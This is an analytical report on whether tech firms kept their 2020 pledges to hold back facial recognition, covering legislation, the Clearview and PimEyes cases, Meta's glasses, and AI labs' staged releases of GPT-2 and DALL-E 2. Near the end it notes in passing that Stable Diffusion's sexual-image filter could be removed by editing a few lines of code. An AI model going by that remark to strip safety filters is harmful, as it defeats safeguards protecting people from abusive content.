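| A pause gives lawmakers a reason to act and time to do it | Laws pass faster after June 2020 |
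| The industry loses an opponent of regulation | Lobbying against limits weakens |
| A firm that breaks the taboo stands out | Journalists, regulators and courts contrast it with firms that held back |

On the day of Microsoft's announcement, the think tank New America issued a statement, *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), calling the three decisions a "wake-up call to policymakers". New America treated Amazon's pause as an admission that the technology carried risks of racial bias, though Amazon had not mentioned bias. Its technology institute had already joined other groups in calling for a moratorium, so the companies' decisions strengthened its argument but did not change its position. The decisions had less effect on other suppliers, and the smaller vendors that CNN contacted planned to keep selling to police.

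### Bills in Congress

In November 2019, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require federal agents to get a court order before using facial recognition. It had made no significant progress by late June 2020 (Vanian, 2020). That month a group of Democrats introduced a much stronger bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act.

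| Introduced | Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act | Federal agents would need a court order |
| June 2020 | Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | Federal agencies would have to stop using the technology |
| June 2021 | Moratorium Act again | As before |
| March 2023 | Moratorium Act again | As before |
| July 2025 | Facial Recognition Act | Limits on police use |
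| February 2026 | ICE Out of Our Faces Act | Immigration and border agencies would have to stop using it |
| September 2026 | A broader moratorium | Federal biometric systems would need explicit approval from Congress |

None of these bills has become law, and the moratorium does not seem to have gained much support between attempts. Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* lists eight sponsors in 2021, and the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023) lists the same eight. The latest version has five Democratic sponsors, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). It goes further than the earlier ones (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026), but it will lapse when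 this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill's sponsors had other reasons for acting besides the companies' pauses. Their 2021 announcement linked to an article about Clearview. The February 2026 bill was a reaction to the Trump administration's use of the technology, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). The bill would also make ICE and CBP delete the data they had collected, and let individuals and state attorneys general sue.

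Hill thinks the best chance for a federal law came earlier. She told Hendrix that there was "so much momentum" in the weeks after she exposed Clearview in January 2020, but that attention then shifted to Covid. If she is right, the companies asked Congress for a law months after it had been most inclined to pass one. The protests put police reform back on the agenda that June, but facial recognition was one of many issues.

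The pauses also gave Congress little useful time. Delay helps lawmakers if the technology stops spreading while they deliberate, because every police department that comes to rely on it is another opponent of a ban. Police could still buy from dozens of other vendors, so the number of departments relying on the technology could keep growing.

### City and state limits

San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, did the same later that year. Boston followed on 24 June 2020, then Portland, Oregon, in September and New Orleans in December. By May 2021 at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities had limited government use, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021).

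Cities then mostly stopped passing such laws. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), a trade body's guide for its members, counted 23 local jurisdictions with such laws in December 2025. The two counts may use different criteria, but they suggest almost no net growth in four and a half years.

States continued to limit police use of facial recognition after the companies' pauses. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts one state with limits in 2017, five by 2019, a dozen in 2022 and 15 by the end of 2024. That is two new states a year before the pauses, a little over two a year in the period that includes them, and one and a half a year afterwards. These rates don't suggest that the companies set off a burst of legislation, though the pandemic disrupted legislatures in 2020 and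 may have hidden a small one.

The laws did get stronger. All five laws in 2019 dealt only with police body cameras, but by 2022 ten states had gone further. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first to require a warrant. Maryland limited police facial recognition searches to a list of serious crimes and required prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches. The companies' pauses may have helped, but so may Clearview and the wrongful arrests. Washington passed its law in March 2020, before any of the three companies had acted. In Detroit the pressure came from a victim, Robert Williams, who sued with the ACLU after police jailed him because of a false match. The 2024 settlement bars officers from putting someone in a photo line-up based on a match alone.

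Some limits did not last:

- **New Orleans** banned police use in 2020 and reversed the ban in July 2022. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) notes that the city led the nation in murders halfway through that year. Officers can now ask a superior for permission to use the software in violent crime investigations, according to Metz, in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*.
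- **Virginia** outlawed use by local police in 2021 and dropped the ban a year later. It still has some of the stronger rules in Laperruque's survey, including accuracy standards and a bar on arresting anyone solely because of a match.
- **California** had a temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras. The state senate tried and failed to make it permanent, as CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reports, and it expired in January 2023.

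New Orleans and Virginia both passed their bans after June 2020, and neither ban lasted two years. Rising crime was the main reason, but Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) also points to increased lobbying by developers of the technology. Vendors that relied on police sales had a strong reason to oppose regulation, whatever Amazon did.

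A company that sincerely refuses to sell facial recognition to police may still oppose other rules, such as a law requiring consent for every faceprint, which would also affect photo tagging, doorbells and phones. Adam Schwartz of EFF, who has lobbied for such a law in Washington, told Michigan Public that it had failed for a "singular reason", which was that technology companies hired lobbyists to protect their profits. Schwartz is a campaigner describing his opponents, and there were probably other reasons too.

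### The Illinois law and Clearview's buyers

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, did more than any other law to change Clearview's conduct. It requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting a faceprint. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Most other states leave enforcement to the attorney general, who also has many other laws to enforce.

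Although each award is small, the total can ruin a company that has collected millions of faces. Lawyers for Clearview's opponents used its confidential accounts to estimate that it was worth about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 each, awards to 225,000 of Illinois's more than 12 million residents would have equalled that value.

The ACLU and several other groups sued Clearview under this law on 28 May 2020, eleven days before IBM's letter to Congress. Some of these groups work with survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers, for whom being found by a stranger can be especially dangerous. Clearview repeated the free-speech argument it had made to the social networks, and by October it had told the court that it had ended all its conduct in Illinois, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and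 the two sides settled in May 2022.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, paid or free, apart from narrow exceptions in the Illinois law. It also bars access for government employees acting on their own account. For five years, until May 2027, Clearview may not serve Illinois's state and local agencies, including police. ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* adds that Clearview agreed to end free trials that officers' employers didn't know about, and to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results.

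One state's law thus closed the private market nationwide. Clearview had already said it was closing its private accounts, but a court order is harder for a company to abandon than its own statement when money runs short. The order would still lapse if lawmakers changed the statute to allow private sales.

The order left Clearview's main business intact. The Illinois law exempts government contractors, so police elsewhere could keep searching its database, and federal agencies could do so even in Illinois. Clearview kept its photos and could continue scraping. It admitted no fault, and the case produced no ruling on whether it had broken the law or whether its free-speech argument was valid. If anything, the settlement pushed Clearview further towards the police and federal customers that many of the plaintiffs' members had most reason to fear.

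Getting money out of Clearview has been much harder. After Hill's exposé, people across the country filed class actions, which a federal court in Illinois combined. Judge Hamilton (2026) recounts in *In re Clearview AI* that a first round of talks collapsed because Clearview could not afford a large payment, and that the two sides then agreed the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company was sold or went public. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 percent of its revenue over a set period. The stake was worth an estimated $51.75 million, but Clearview did not have to pay that sum in cash.

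The arrangement gave Clearview's victims a financial interest in Clearview's success. Two members of the class objected that their compensation would depend on the growth of the business they were suing. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia supported their appeal. None of the eight original class representatives had accepted the deal, and the lawyers replaced them all.

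In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the settlement because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get the least, not because of the stake. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everybody else one. The case went back to the lower court, so the class still has nothing six years after the first suits.

According to Hamilton's opinion, when a state passes a biometric privacy law that applies to Clearview, the company extends its opt-out programme to that state or stops doing business there. It has done this for California and Virginia but not for New York, where a biometric bill had passed only the state senate. Google's withholding and the 2020 pauses were equally well known in all these states. If they had created a norm that Clearview respected, the company should behave the same way in each state.

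### European fines and the case in London

Europe also had a strong law before Clearview became known. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK copied into its own law, has applied since 2018 and gives special protection to faceprints used to identify people. In May 2021 Privacy International and other campaign groups complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions. Regulators in all five found its conduct illegal, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*.

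France, Italy and Greece fined Clearview. The French fine was about $20 million, and Newsio (2023) reported that Clearview had refused to pay it. Hill told Hendrix in 2023 that the company had paid none of its European fines and that regulators had failed to get their citizens removed from its database.

Even so, Clearview left Europe. It had been running trials with a number of police agencies abroad, and Hill said the regulators had "effectively" pushed it out. A likely reason is that its customers could not ignore the law as easily as it could, since police agencies can't move out of a regulator's reach. Sweden fined its own police authority more than $300,000 for using Clearview, and few agencies would pay for a tool that might bring them a fine.

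The UK's legal dispute with Clearview has been the longest. In May 2022 its Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its scraping of UK residents' photos. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power to act against it. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

UK data protection law reaches a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The Upper Tribunal held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later build a profile of a person can count as monitoring, even if nobody is watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose work is related to monitoring by its customers.

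Clearview challenged this ruling in the Court of Appeal on 19–21 October 2026. It argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Such an order would presumably be hard to obey because a scraped photo rarely shows which country the person lives in.

Clearview also argued that the law does not apply because it works for foreign governments. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), Clearview loses if the court finds that it monitors people itself. If only its customers do, the judges must decide whether serving foreign police takes a private company outside the law. Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side and is Rijo's source for this account, says it does not, because immunity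 belongs to governments and not to their suppliers.

More than four years after the regulator imposed the fine, the two sides are still arguing about whether it had the power to do so, and there appears to be no judgment yet. If the regulator wins, the case will only go back to the first tribunal, which has yet to consider whether the fine was justified.

### A ban on scraping faces

The EU has since prohibited Clearview's method. Its AI Act of 2024 bars companies from selling, putting into service or using in the EU any AI system that creates or expands face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of photos from the internet or security cameras. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 a violation can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

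The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not include this ban. The European Parliament added it in 2023, after several regulators had ruled against Clearview. The ban reads like a description of Clearview's business, which suggests that lawmakers were reacting more to this small entrant's actions than to Google's restraint.

The ban is easier to enforce than the GDPR in one respect, because a regulator need not argue about consent or legitimate purposes. But the AI Act mainly governs systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose results somebody uses there, so it adds little against an American company that searches European faces for American police. It should cover a website that sells searches to Europeans, but a regulator would have to reach the owner to enforce it.

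### Nobody can find PimEyes

Regulators and courts have had almost no success against PimEyes. In July 2020, Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, complained about it to Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority considered PimEyes's practices illegal, but in November 2025 it closed the case after sending the company an "information letter", reasoning that PimEyes was based in Dubai and did not answer enquiries.

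On 30 April 2026 the privacy group noyb announced a lawsuit, with Marx as the claimant, to make the authority reconsider. In *No action taken against PimEyes*, noyb complains that the authority never checked whether the addresses on the company's website were real. It suggests that officials could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data or act against its Georgian managing director personally. These measures might not work, but noyb objects that the authority has not tried them.

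Brandon Wise, an American lawyer, sued PimEyes on behalf of five Illinois residents whose photos were in its collection. He tried to serve the papers in three countries but couldn't find anyone from the company, and the case ended after nearly two years without a hearing.

PimEyes responded to the Illinois law by blocking users in the state, though unreliably, but kept residents' faces in its collection. A company that expects never to pay has little reason to do more. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of having to pay a €20 million fine, that deters it about as much as a certain bill for €200,000.

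Clearview was easier for regulators to reach than PimEyes because it had a New York office and investors, and wanted government contracts. Its buyers also had to obey the law. PimEyes sells to individuals, and a regulator can hardly pursue them all.

Inaction may also weaken the norm that restraint was supposed to protect. In *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*, a statement for the Chaos Computer Club, kantorkel (2026) argues that years of tolerating PimEyes have made face search look normal, and that the German government now uses such services as a model for its own surveillance plans. The club opposes those plans, so it has a reason to state the connection strongly. Still, when a product operates openly for nine years, people do learn to expect that nobody will stop it.

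### Restraint or scandal?

Google's decision to withhold face search probably helped make Clearview a scandal. In her first article, in January 2020, Hill reported that companies capable of releasing such a tool had refrained, and she repeated Schmidt's remark that Google had held it back. Readers could quickly judge Clearview as a company that had done something even Google would not do. If Google had been selling face search since 2012, Clearview might have looked like a cheap competitor.

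Withholding face search may also have made regulation politically easier. By 2020 no large company had a public face search business to defend, so European lawmakers could ban scraped databases without threatening a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The firm with the most to lose was a start-up with little political support in Brussels. There is no direct evidence that the lack of a popular product affected the vote, though such products tend to attract defenders.

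However, people have objected to face recognition even when no famous company had held it back. In 2001 the authorities in Tampa, Florida, scanned faces in the Super Bowl crowd without telling anyone. One vendor told Hill that he expected the uproar to put him out of business. After the attacks of 11 September that year, customers called him asking for the technology in schools, malls and airports. Secretly searching innocent people's faces seems to be enough to cause a scandal, and Clearview had done this to a large part of the country.

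Restraint had even less influence on the legal cases. The Illinois claim depended on whether Clearview had obtained consent, and the British one depends on whether it monitors people. Neither question requires a judge to consider what Google did. Illinois and the EU had passed the relevant laws before Clearview was widely known, and the ACLU had sued Clearview before IBM, Amazon or Microsoft announced any restraint.

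The scandal and the older laws explain most of what happened to Clearview. Google's decision to withhold the capability made the scandal somewhat worse. The June 2020 pauses are hard to connect with any particular law. They may have encouraged a few city councils and state legislators that year, but the protests were already doing so.

The older laws were also more durable than public anger, which faded after September 2001 and again when Covid arrived. The Illinois law was still in force when people stopped paying attention, and the ACLU's case against Clearview continued through the pandemic until the company settled.

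## Whether the leading firms kept to their restraint

The anger of June 2020 faded, and strict laws applied only in some places, so firms that had held back to avoid criticism had less and less reason to continue. Even so, by December 2026 none of the five leading firms was known to have released a tool that lets the public identify strangers. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was known to have resumed selling face matching to US police departments. IBM had taken a government contract that is hard to reconcile with the spirit of its 2020 letter. Meta (Facebook until 2021) had built face recognition for its smart glasses and sent the code to millions of phones without switching it on.

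### The costs that keep a firm out

A firm that cares only about money holds back as long as

expected legal cost + expected reputational cost > profit given up

The expected legal cost is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the size of the payment.

A small entrant can change all three terms. By selling the product openly it makes the idea familiar, so the next firm attracts less blame. If it finds many customers, it shows that there is money to be made. But it may also provoke lawsuits, and these teach every other firm what a court will enforce. Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars a year:

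| | Before the entrant | After it finds customers | After courts enforce the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of having to pay** | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| **Size of payment** | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Expected legal cost** | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| **Reputational cost** | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| **Profit given up** | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| **Decision** | Hold back (450 > 300) | Release (300 < 400) | Hold back (600 > 400) |

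Legal liability usually costs a leading firm much more than an entrant, because a court can collect only what the defendant has. The people suing Clearview had to negotiate over a share of its future value, whereas Meta has paid billions. The same law can restrain a large company but have little effect on the start-up whose example it is tempted to follow.

An entrant can also show that demand is small. Clearview, the best-known seller of face search to police, had $16 million in annual recurring revenue in 2024. That much revenue would be negligible for Amazon and was a poor reason to risk another round of protests.

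### Amazon

Amazon's pause was due to end on 10 June 2021, but that May the company extended it indefinitely. Crockford and Takei, writing for the ACLU, called this a major win and said Amazon had done the right thing "at least for the time being". Their caution was reasonable, because Amazon had set no condition for ending the pause and could resume sales whenever it liked without breaking a promise. Congress had passed none of the rules Amazon had said it hoped for. Letting the pause lapse would have restarted the argument for the sake of very few known customers.

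Doubts about the pause arose in January 2024, when FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's public list of AI projects included an FBI project, then at an early stage, to use Rekognition to search images and videos for things such as weapons and explosives. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that many of Rekognition's features have nothing to do with faces. The service can indeed also label objects and read text. But Amazon now described the moratorium as covering police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, which is narrower than the wording of its 2020 blog post. The FBI's project is not evidence that Amazon broke its pledge, but outsiders can't rule that out, because Amazon had left it unclear in 2020 whether "police" included federal agencies.

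Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, began offering a feature called Familiar Faces in December 2025. An owner can label up to 50 regular visitors, and the camera then announces them by name. The feature falls outside the 2020 pledge because the buyers are households. It does not identify strangers, though the camera has to scan everyone who comes to the door.

Ring did not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, all of which restrict private companies' use of biometrics. Google had already withheld a similar feature from its Nest cameras in Illinois. If these companies were mainly worried about their reputations, they would have little reason to vary the feature by location. This suggests that, at least for home cameras, the law was the main restraint.

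### IBM

Crockford and Takei considered IBM's announcement the most impressive of the three made in June 2020, because IBM was leaving the business altogether. In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. IBM agreed to provide a platform for police and immigration officers to compare fingerprints and photos of faces with those on file.

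IBM answered that the platform was not general-purpose facial recognition and could not accept video, which a system for picking faces out of a crowd would normally need. Read literally, IBM's 2020 letter allows such a platform. Krishna had ruled out general-purpose products, mass surveillance and racial profiling, and comparing a suspect's photo with a police file is not necessarily any of these.

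Searching a police file for a suspect's face was one of the main uses people objected to in 2020, and most readers of IBM's letter would have thought the company was giving it up. IBM kept to the letter's wording but narrowed what the pledge meant in practice. Money may have been a factor, since the contract was worth roughly four times Clearview's annual revenue, though IBM would earn it over several years.

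### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft, by contrast, widened its restrictions. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply before using its software to identify faces, and it withdrew features that guessed a person's emotions, age or gender. In May 2024 it changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, to bar US police departments from using it for facial recognition. This closed a gap that hardly existed in 2020, when police needed purpose-built software to compare faces. Police in other countries could still use the service for some kinds of facial recognition, but not to identify people in real time through body cameras.

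A year after the original pledge, Crockford and Takei described Microsoft as "trailing its peers" because it was lobbying for rules that civil rights groups opposed. The pledge has lasted partly because Congress has still passed no national law, so Microsoft has never had to decide whether one was good enough.

Google has no known police customers for face recognition either, and Crockford and Takei wrote in 2021 that they knew of none. Its image analysis service for businesses can detect that a photo contains a face but, according to Google's documentation, does not recognize particular individuals. Google made one narrow exception in 2019, for approved media firms that wanted to find celebrities in their footage. It has not announced that it has answered the "important technology and policy questions" it raised in 2018, so that promise appears to stand.

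Google has weakened its broader commitments. In February 2025 it removed a promise from its AI principles not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. The change did not mention faces, but critics could have cited that promise against a future product. Meanwhile, the legal risk grew. Three months later Google agreed to pay Texas about $1.4 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one that it had collected people's face and voice data without consent.

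### What photo tagging cost Facebook

Facebook's legal trouble came from photo tagging, the feature that had suggested friends' names since 2011. A 2015 lawsuit over the feature under the Illinois consent law ended in a $650 million settlement in 2021. Texas also sued over the feature and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*.

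In November 2021 the company shut down the tagging feature and said it would delete more than a billion people's faceprints. It said face recognition was helpful in many cases but cited "growing concerns" about the technology in general.

Hill has noted that consumer technology companies such as Google and Facebook were reluctant to release face recognition after the 2015 lawsuit, Biometric Update reports. The dates fit her view, except that Google began withholding it four years before the suit. Facebook ended tagging in 2021, when Clearview had been notorious for almost two years. Facebook was moving away from face recognition by then, so a small entrant's example was not enough to loosen its restraint.

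The two settlements total $2.05 billion, less than five days of Meta's 2024 revenue. Smart glasses could be a bigger legal risk than tagging, because they record people who have no account with Meta and never agreed to its terms. At the Illinois minimum of $1,000 each, a million such people could claim $1 billion. EFF warned in February 2026 that releasing face recognition on the glasses would cost Meta billions in legal battles. EFF is a campaign group that wanted Meta to drop the idea, but the earlier settlements make its estimate plausible.

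### Name Tag

Meta considered face recognition for the first version of its Ray-Ban camera glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical difficulties and ethical doubts, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). It returned to the technology in stages. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition on its social networks again, to catch scam adverts that used celebrities' faces and to help people locked out of their accounts. By May 2025 the press was reporting that Meta was testing "super sensing", a mode that keeps the glasses' cameras and sensors on so that an AI assistant can help wearers remember their day.

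In a 2025 memo, staff at Meta's hardware division planned a feature called Name Tag, which would identify people and let the wearer ask Meta's AI assistant about them. They planned to release it first at a conference for the blind and then to the general public. They proposed launching "during a dynamic political environment", when "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other things. The New York Times published the plan in February 2026.

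The staff who wrote this thought people still objected but expected the objectors to be busy, which would reduce the reputational damage for a time. This mechanism differs from an entrant making a product familiar, and it is less durable because the groups could return to the subject after the launch.

EPIC wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general as soon as Meta's plan leaked, and later joined a coalition letter to Meta, the maker of Ray-Ban glasses and several parts of the government. In March, Senators Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They accepted that the feature might help blind people, but asked how Meta would get consent from every passer-by and whether it would match faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles.

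Meta told WIRED that spring, "Our competitors offer this type of facial recognition product, we do not," and said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing anything. Gizmodo reprinted the statement.

### The code in the app

Meta had been sending customers its face recognition code for months. WIRED reported in early June 2026 that the Meta AI app, which runs the company's smart glasses, contained the unreleased system. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the code had been in the app since January and was on 50 million phones. Some of those phones belonged to people without the glasses, since the app also works as a chatbot.

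EFF confirmed the finding by examining the app's code. Once switched on, the system would convert each new face in view into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers and compare it with the faceprints stored for that wearer. Another researcher connected a phone to a computer and added a face by hand, and the glasses then detected it. But customers could not use the feature, and a security researcher found that it was not running or sending biometric data to Meta, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*.

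The system WIRED found would notify wearers when they met somebody whose face the glasses had already captured. Unlike the face search that Facebook had withheld, it couldn't name a person the wearer had never met, because it would rely on a private collection of past encounters. At four bytes for each number in a faceprint, the faceprints of 1,000 people would take up about 8 megabytes and easily fit on a phone.

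Meta could therefore truthfully say that it was not building a central face database while still collecting people's faceprints without their consent. Constantin describes the system as storing unrecognized faces on the phone. To turn it into a face search, Meta would mainly have to connect the same matching program to its own named profiles. This would take little technical work, since Meta already holds the photos, but it would greatly affect everybody else.

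Meta released a new version of the app on 5 June, one day after WIRED's report, and EFF found that the face recognition code was gone. EFF saw the removal as a concession to public demands. Meta denied that the timing was related to the report. The one-day gap makes a coincidence hard to believe, though Meta might already have been planning the update.

On the day of the update, Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels called the coverage "sensational". He said nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta had made no final decision on what to do, "if anything". His claim that nothing had shipped is true only if shipping means switching the feature on. TechCentral.ie also quotes Mario Trujillo, a lawyer at EFF, who thought the dormant code created no legal liability but a launch could create a great deal. So Meta could develop the feature up to the point of launch without much legal risk, and then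 wait.

Meta did not give up the idea. In July Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, said in an interview that blind users most often asked to know who was in the room with them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him as saying these users wanted to recognize people they knew and were "not asking for a global central database of faces". Veterans with brain injuries had asked for something similar. These requests are good reasons to build a limited tool, but they don't explain why the 2025 plan included a release to the general public or why the people who wrote it wanted to avoid attention.

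Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, reports that in August the patent office published a Meta patent on using face recognition in a system such as its glasses to identify people and assemble video highlights of an evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence that a product is coming.

By autumn the glasses had a bad reputation for other reasons. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) describes men secretly filming women they were harassing, and contractors in Kenya viewing sexual footage from the devices. Meta had responded by stopping the glasses from recording when someone covered the warning light and by launching a version without a camera. Adding face recognition then would have undone much of this effort.

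Wyden and Markey wrote to Zuckerberg again at the end of October. This letter was mostly about covert filming and the use of intimate images to train AI, rather than Name Tag. But the senators also asked whether people could have their biometric data deleted (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*). They gave Meta until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). No reply seems to have become public by early December.

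### Did Clearview and PimEyes bring Meta back?

Meta's statement about its competitors is the most direct evidence that other firms' products mattered. Meta did not name them, and Clearview and PimEyes are odd candidates because neither sells glasses to the public. Clearview's 2022 contract for facial recognition glasses was with the US Air Force. Whichever firms Meta had in mind, it was using their conduct to make its own plans look ordinary, which is how one would expect an entrant to reduce the reputational risk to a leading firm.

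PimEyes also made Meta's restraint less effective. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to face search engines, including PimEyes, to look up strangers' faces automatically. After that, Meta could no longer keep face search off its glasses just by not building it. But news coverage treated the demonstration as a warning about the glasses, so the demonstration may have increased the reputational risk of releasing an official version as much as it reduced that risk.

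The timing suggests that the small entrants don't deserve most of the blame. In 2017, when Clearview's founders were just starting and PimEyes was a hobby project, Facebook's engineers already had a phone mounted on a baseball cap that could identify people by name. Facebook considered adding face recognition to its glasses in 2021, a year after Clearview became famous, and decided against it. If the entrants' example had been decisive, Facebook would probably have added the feature then.

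By 2025, Meta was selling glasses that people wore in public, with an AI assistant that would be more useful if it could identify the people the wearer was talking to. Face recognition could now help sell a device the company cared about, whereas in 2011 or 2017 nobody had a clear idea of who would pay for it. The Trump administration was also friendlier to technology companies and wanted fewer rules on AI. The 2025 memo is good evidence that politics affected Meta's choice of when to launch. It is weaker evidence of why Meta wanted the feature at all, which the glasses probably explain better.

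Suppliers that had never stopped selling facial recognition may also have helped Meta move back toward it. WIRED reported that Meta had been in talks about the glasses with Rank One, a facial recognition firm that also works for the US government. Meta criticized the report and denied having concrete plans, according to Social Media Today. If the talks took place, Meta had shut down its own system but was considering help from a firm that kept selling the technology. However, Rank One is a conventional vendor and would probably have existed even if no one had built a public face search.

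Meta would probably have developed Name Tag even if Clearview and PimEyes had never existed, though their presence made the plan somewhat easier to defend. The lawsuits and bad publicity did not stop Meta from building the feature, but they best explain why it was still unreleased in December 2026.

| Firm | Pledge or restraint | Status in late 2026 | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | One-year pause in police use of Rekognition | Extended indefinitely in 2021, with no known return to police face matching. The FBI project may fall outside it, and Ring's feature does | Police sales were worth little and protests were costly |
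| **IBM** | No general-purpose facial recognition | Narrowed in practice by the 2023 Home Office contract | A valuable contract that the wording of the letter allowed |
| **Microsoft** | No sales to US police until a national law passes | No known breach, and wider since 2024 | Congress has passed no law, and the company had no police customers to lose |
| **Google** | Face search withheld, and no general-purpose face recognition service for businesses | No known release of either | Legal risk and public scrutiny, with no clear profit to set against them |
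| **Meta** | Naming of strangers withheld, and photo tagging ended in 2021 | Face recognition for glasses built, removed from the app after exposure and still unreleased | Smart glasses and politics for the return, lawsuits and bad publicity for the delay |

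## How soon others matched AI models that labs held back

Since 2019 AI companies have also held back programs that write text, make pictures, imitate voices or break into computers. Other groups usually offered something comparable within months. A start-up had been selling voice imitation for over a year before anyone outside a leading lab knew that the lab was holding it back.

### GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and Voice Engine

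In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit lab, announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text it is given. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. It held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because the lab feared that people would use it to mass-produce propaganda and spam. OpenAI released two intermediate versions, in May and August, while outside researchers studied the risks.

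That August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size model. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They had never worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned that text, so they had to guess, but their model did about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

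OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Larger models had appeared since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other labs a complete example of a staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell survey found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the next largest model's, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

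Most of the groups that could have released a copy of GPT-2 did not. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing the large version, and Grover's makers kept back their own largest models. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI's example seems to have persuaded several well-known organisations, but two students still made the capability available. Their release makes OpenAI's restraint look pointless, and some researchers told MIT Technology Review that it was.

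DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, followed a similar course. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022 and gave access first to a small group of testers, then to people on a waiting list. It banned violent and sexual images and tried to stop the program from producing real people's faces. On 22 August Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run on a good home computer. Users could remove its filter for sexual images by changing a few lines of code.

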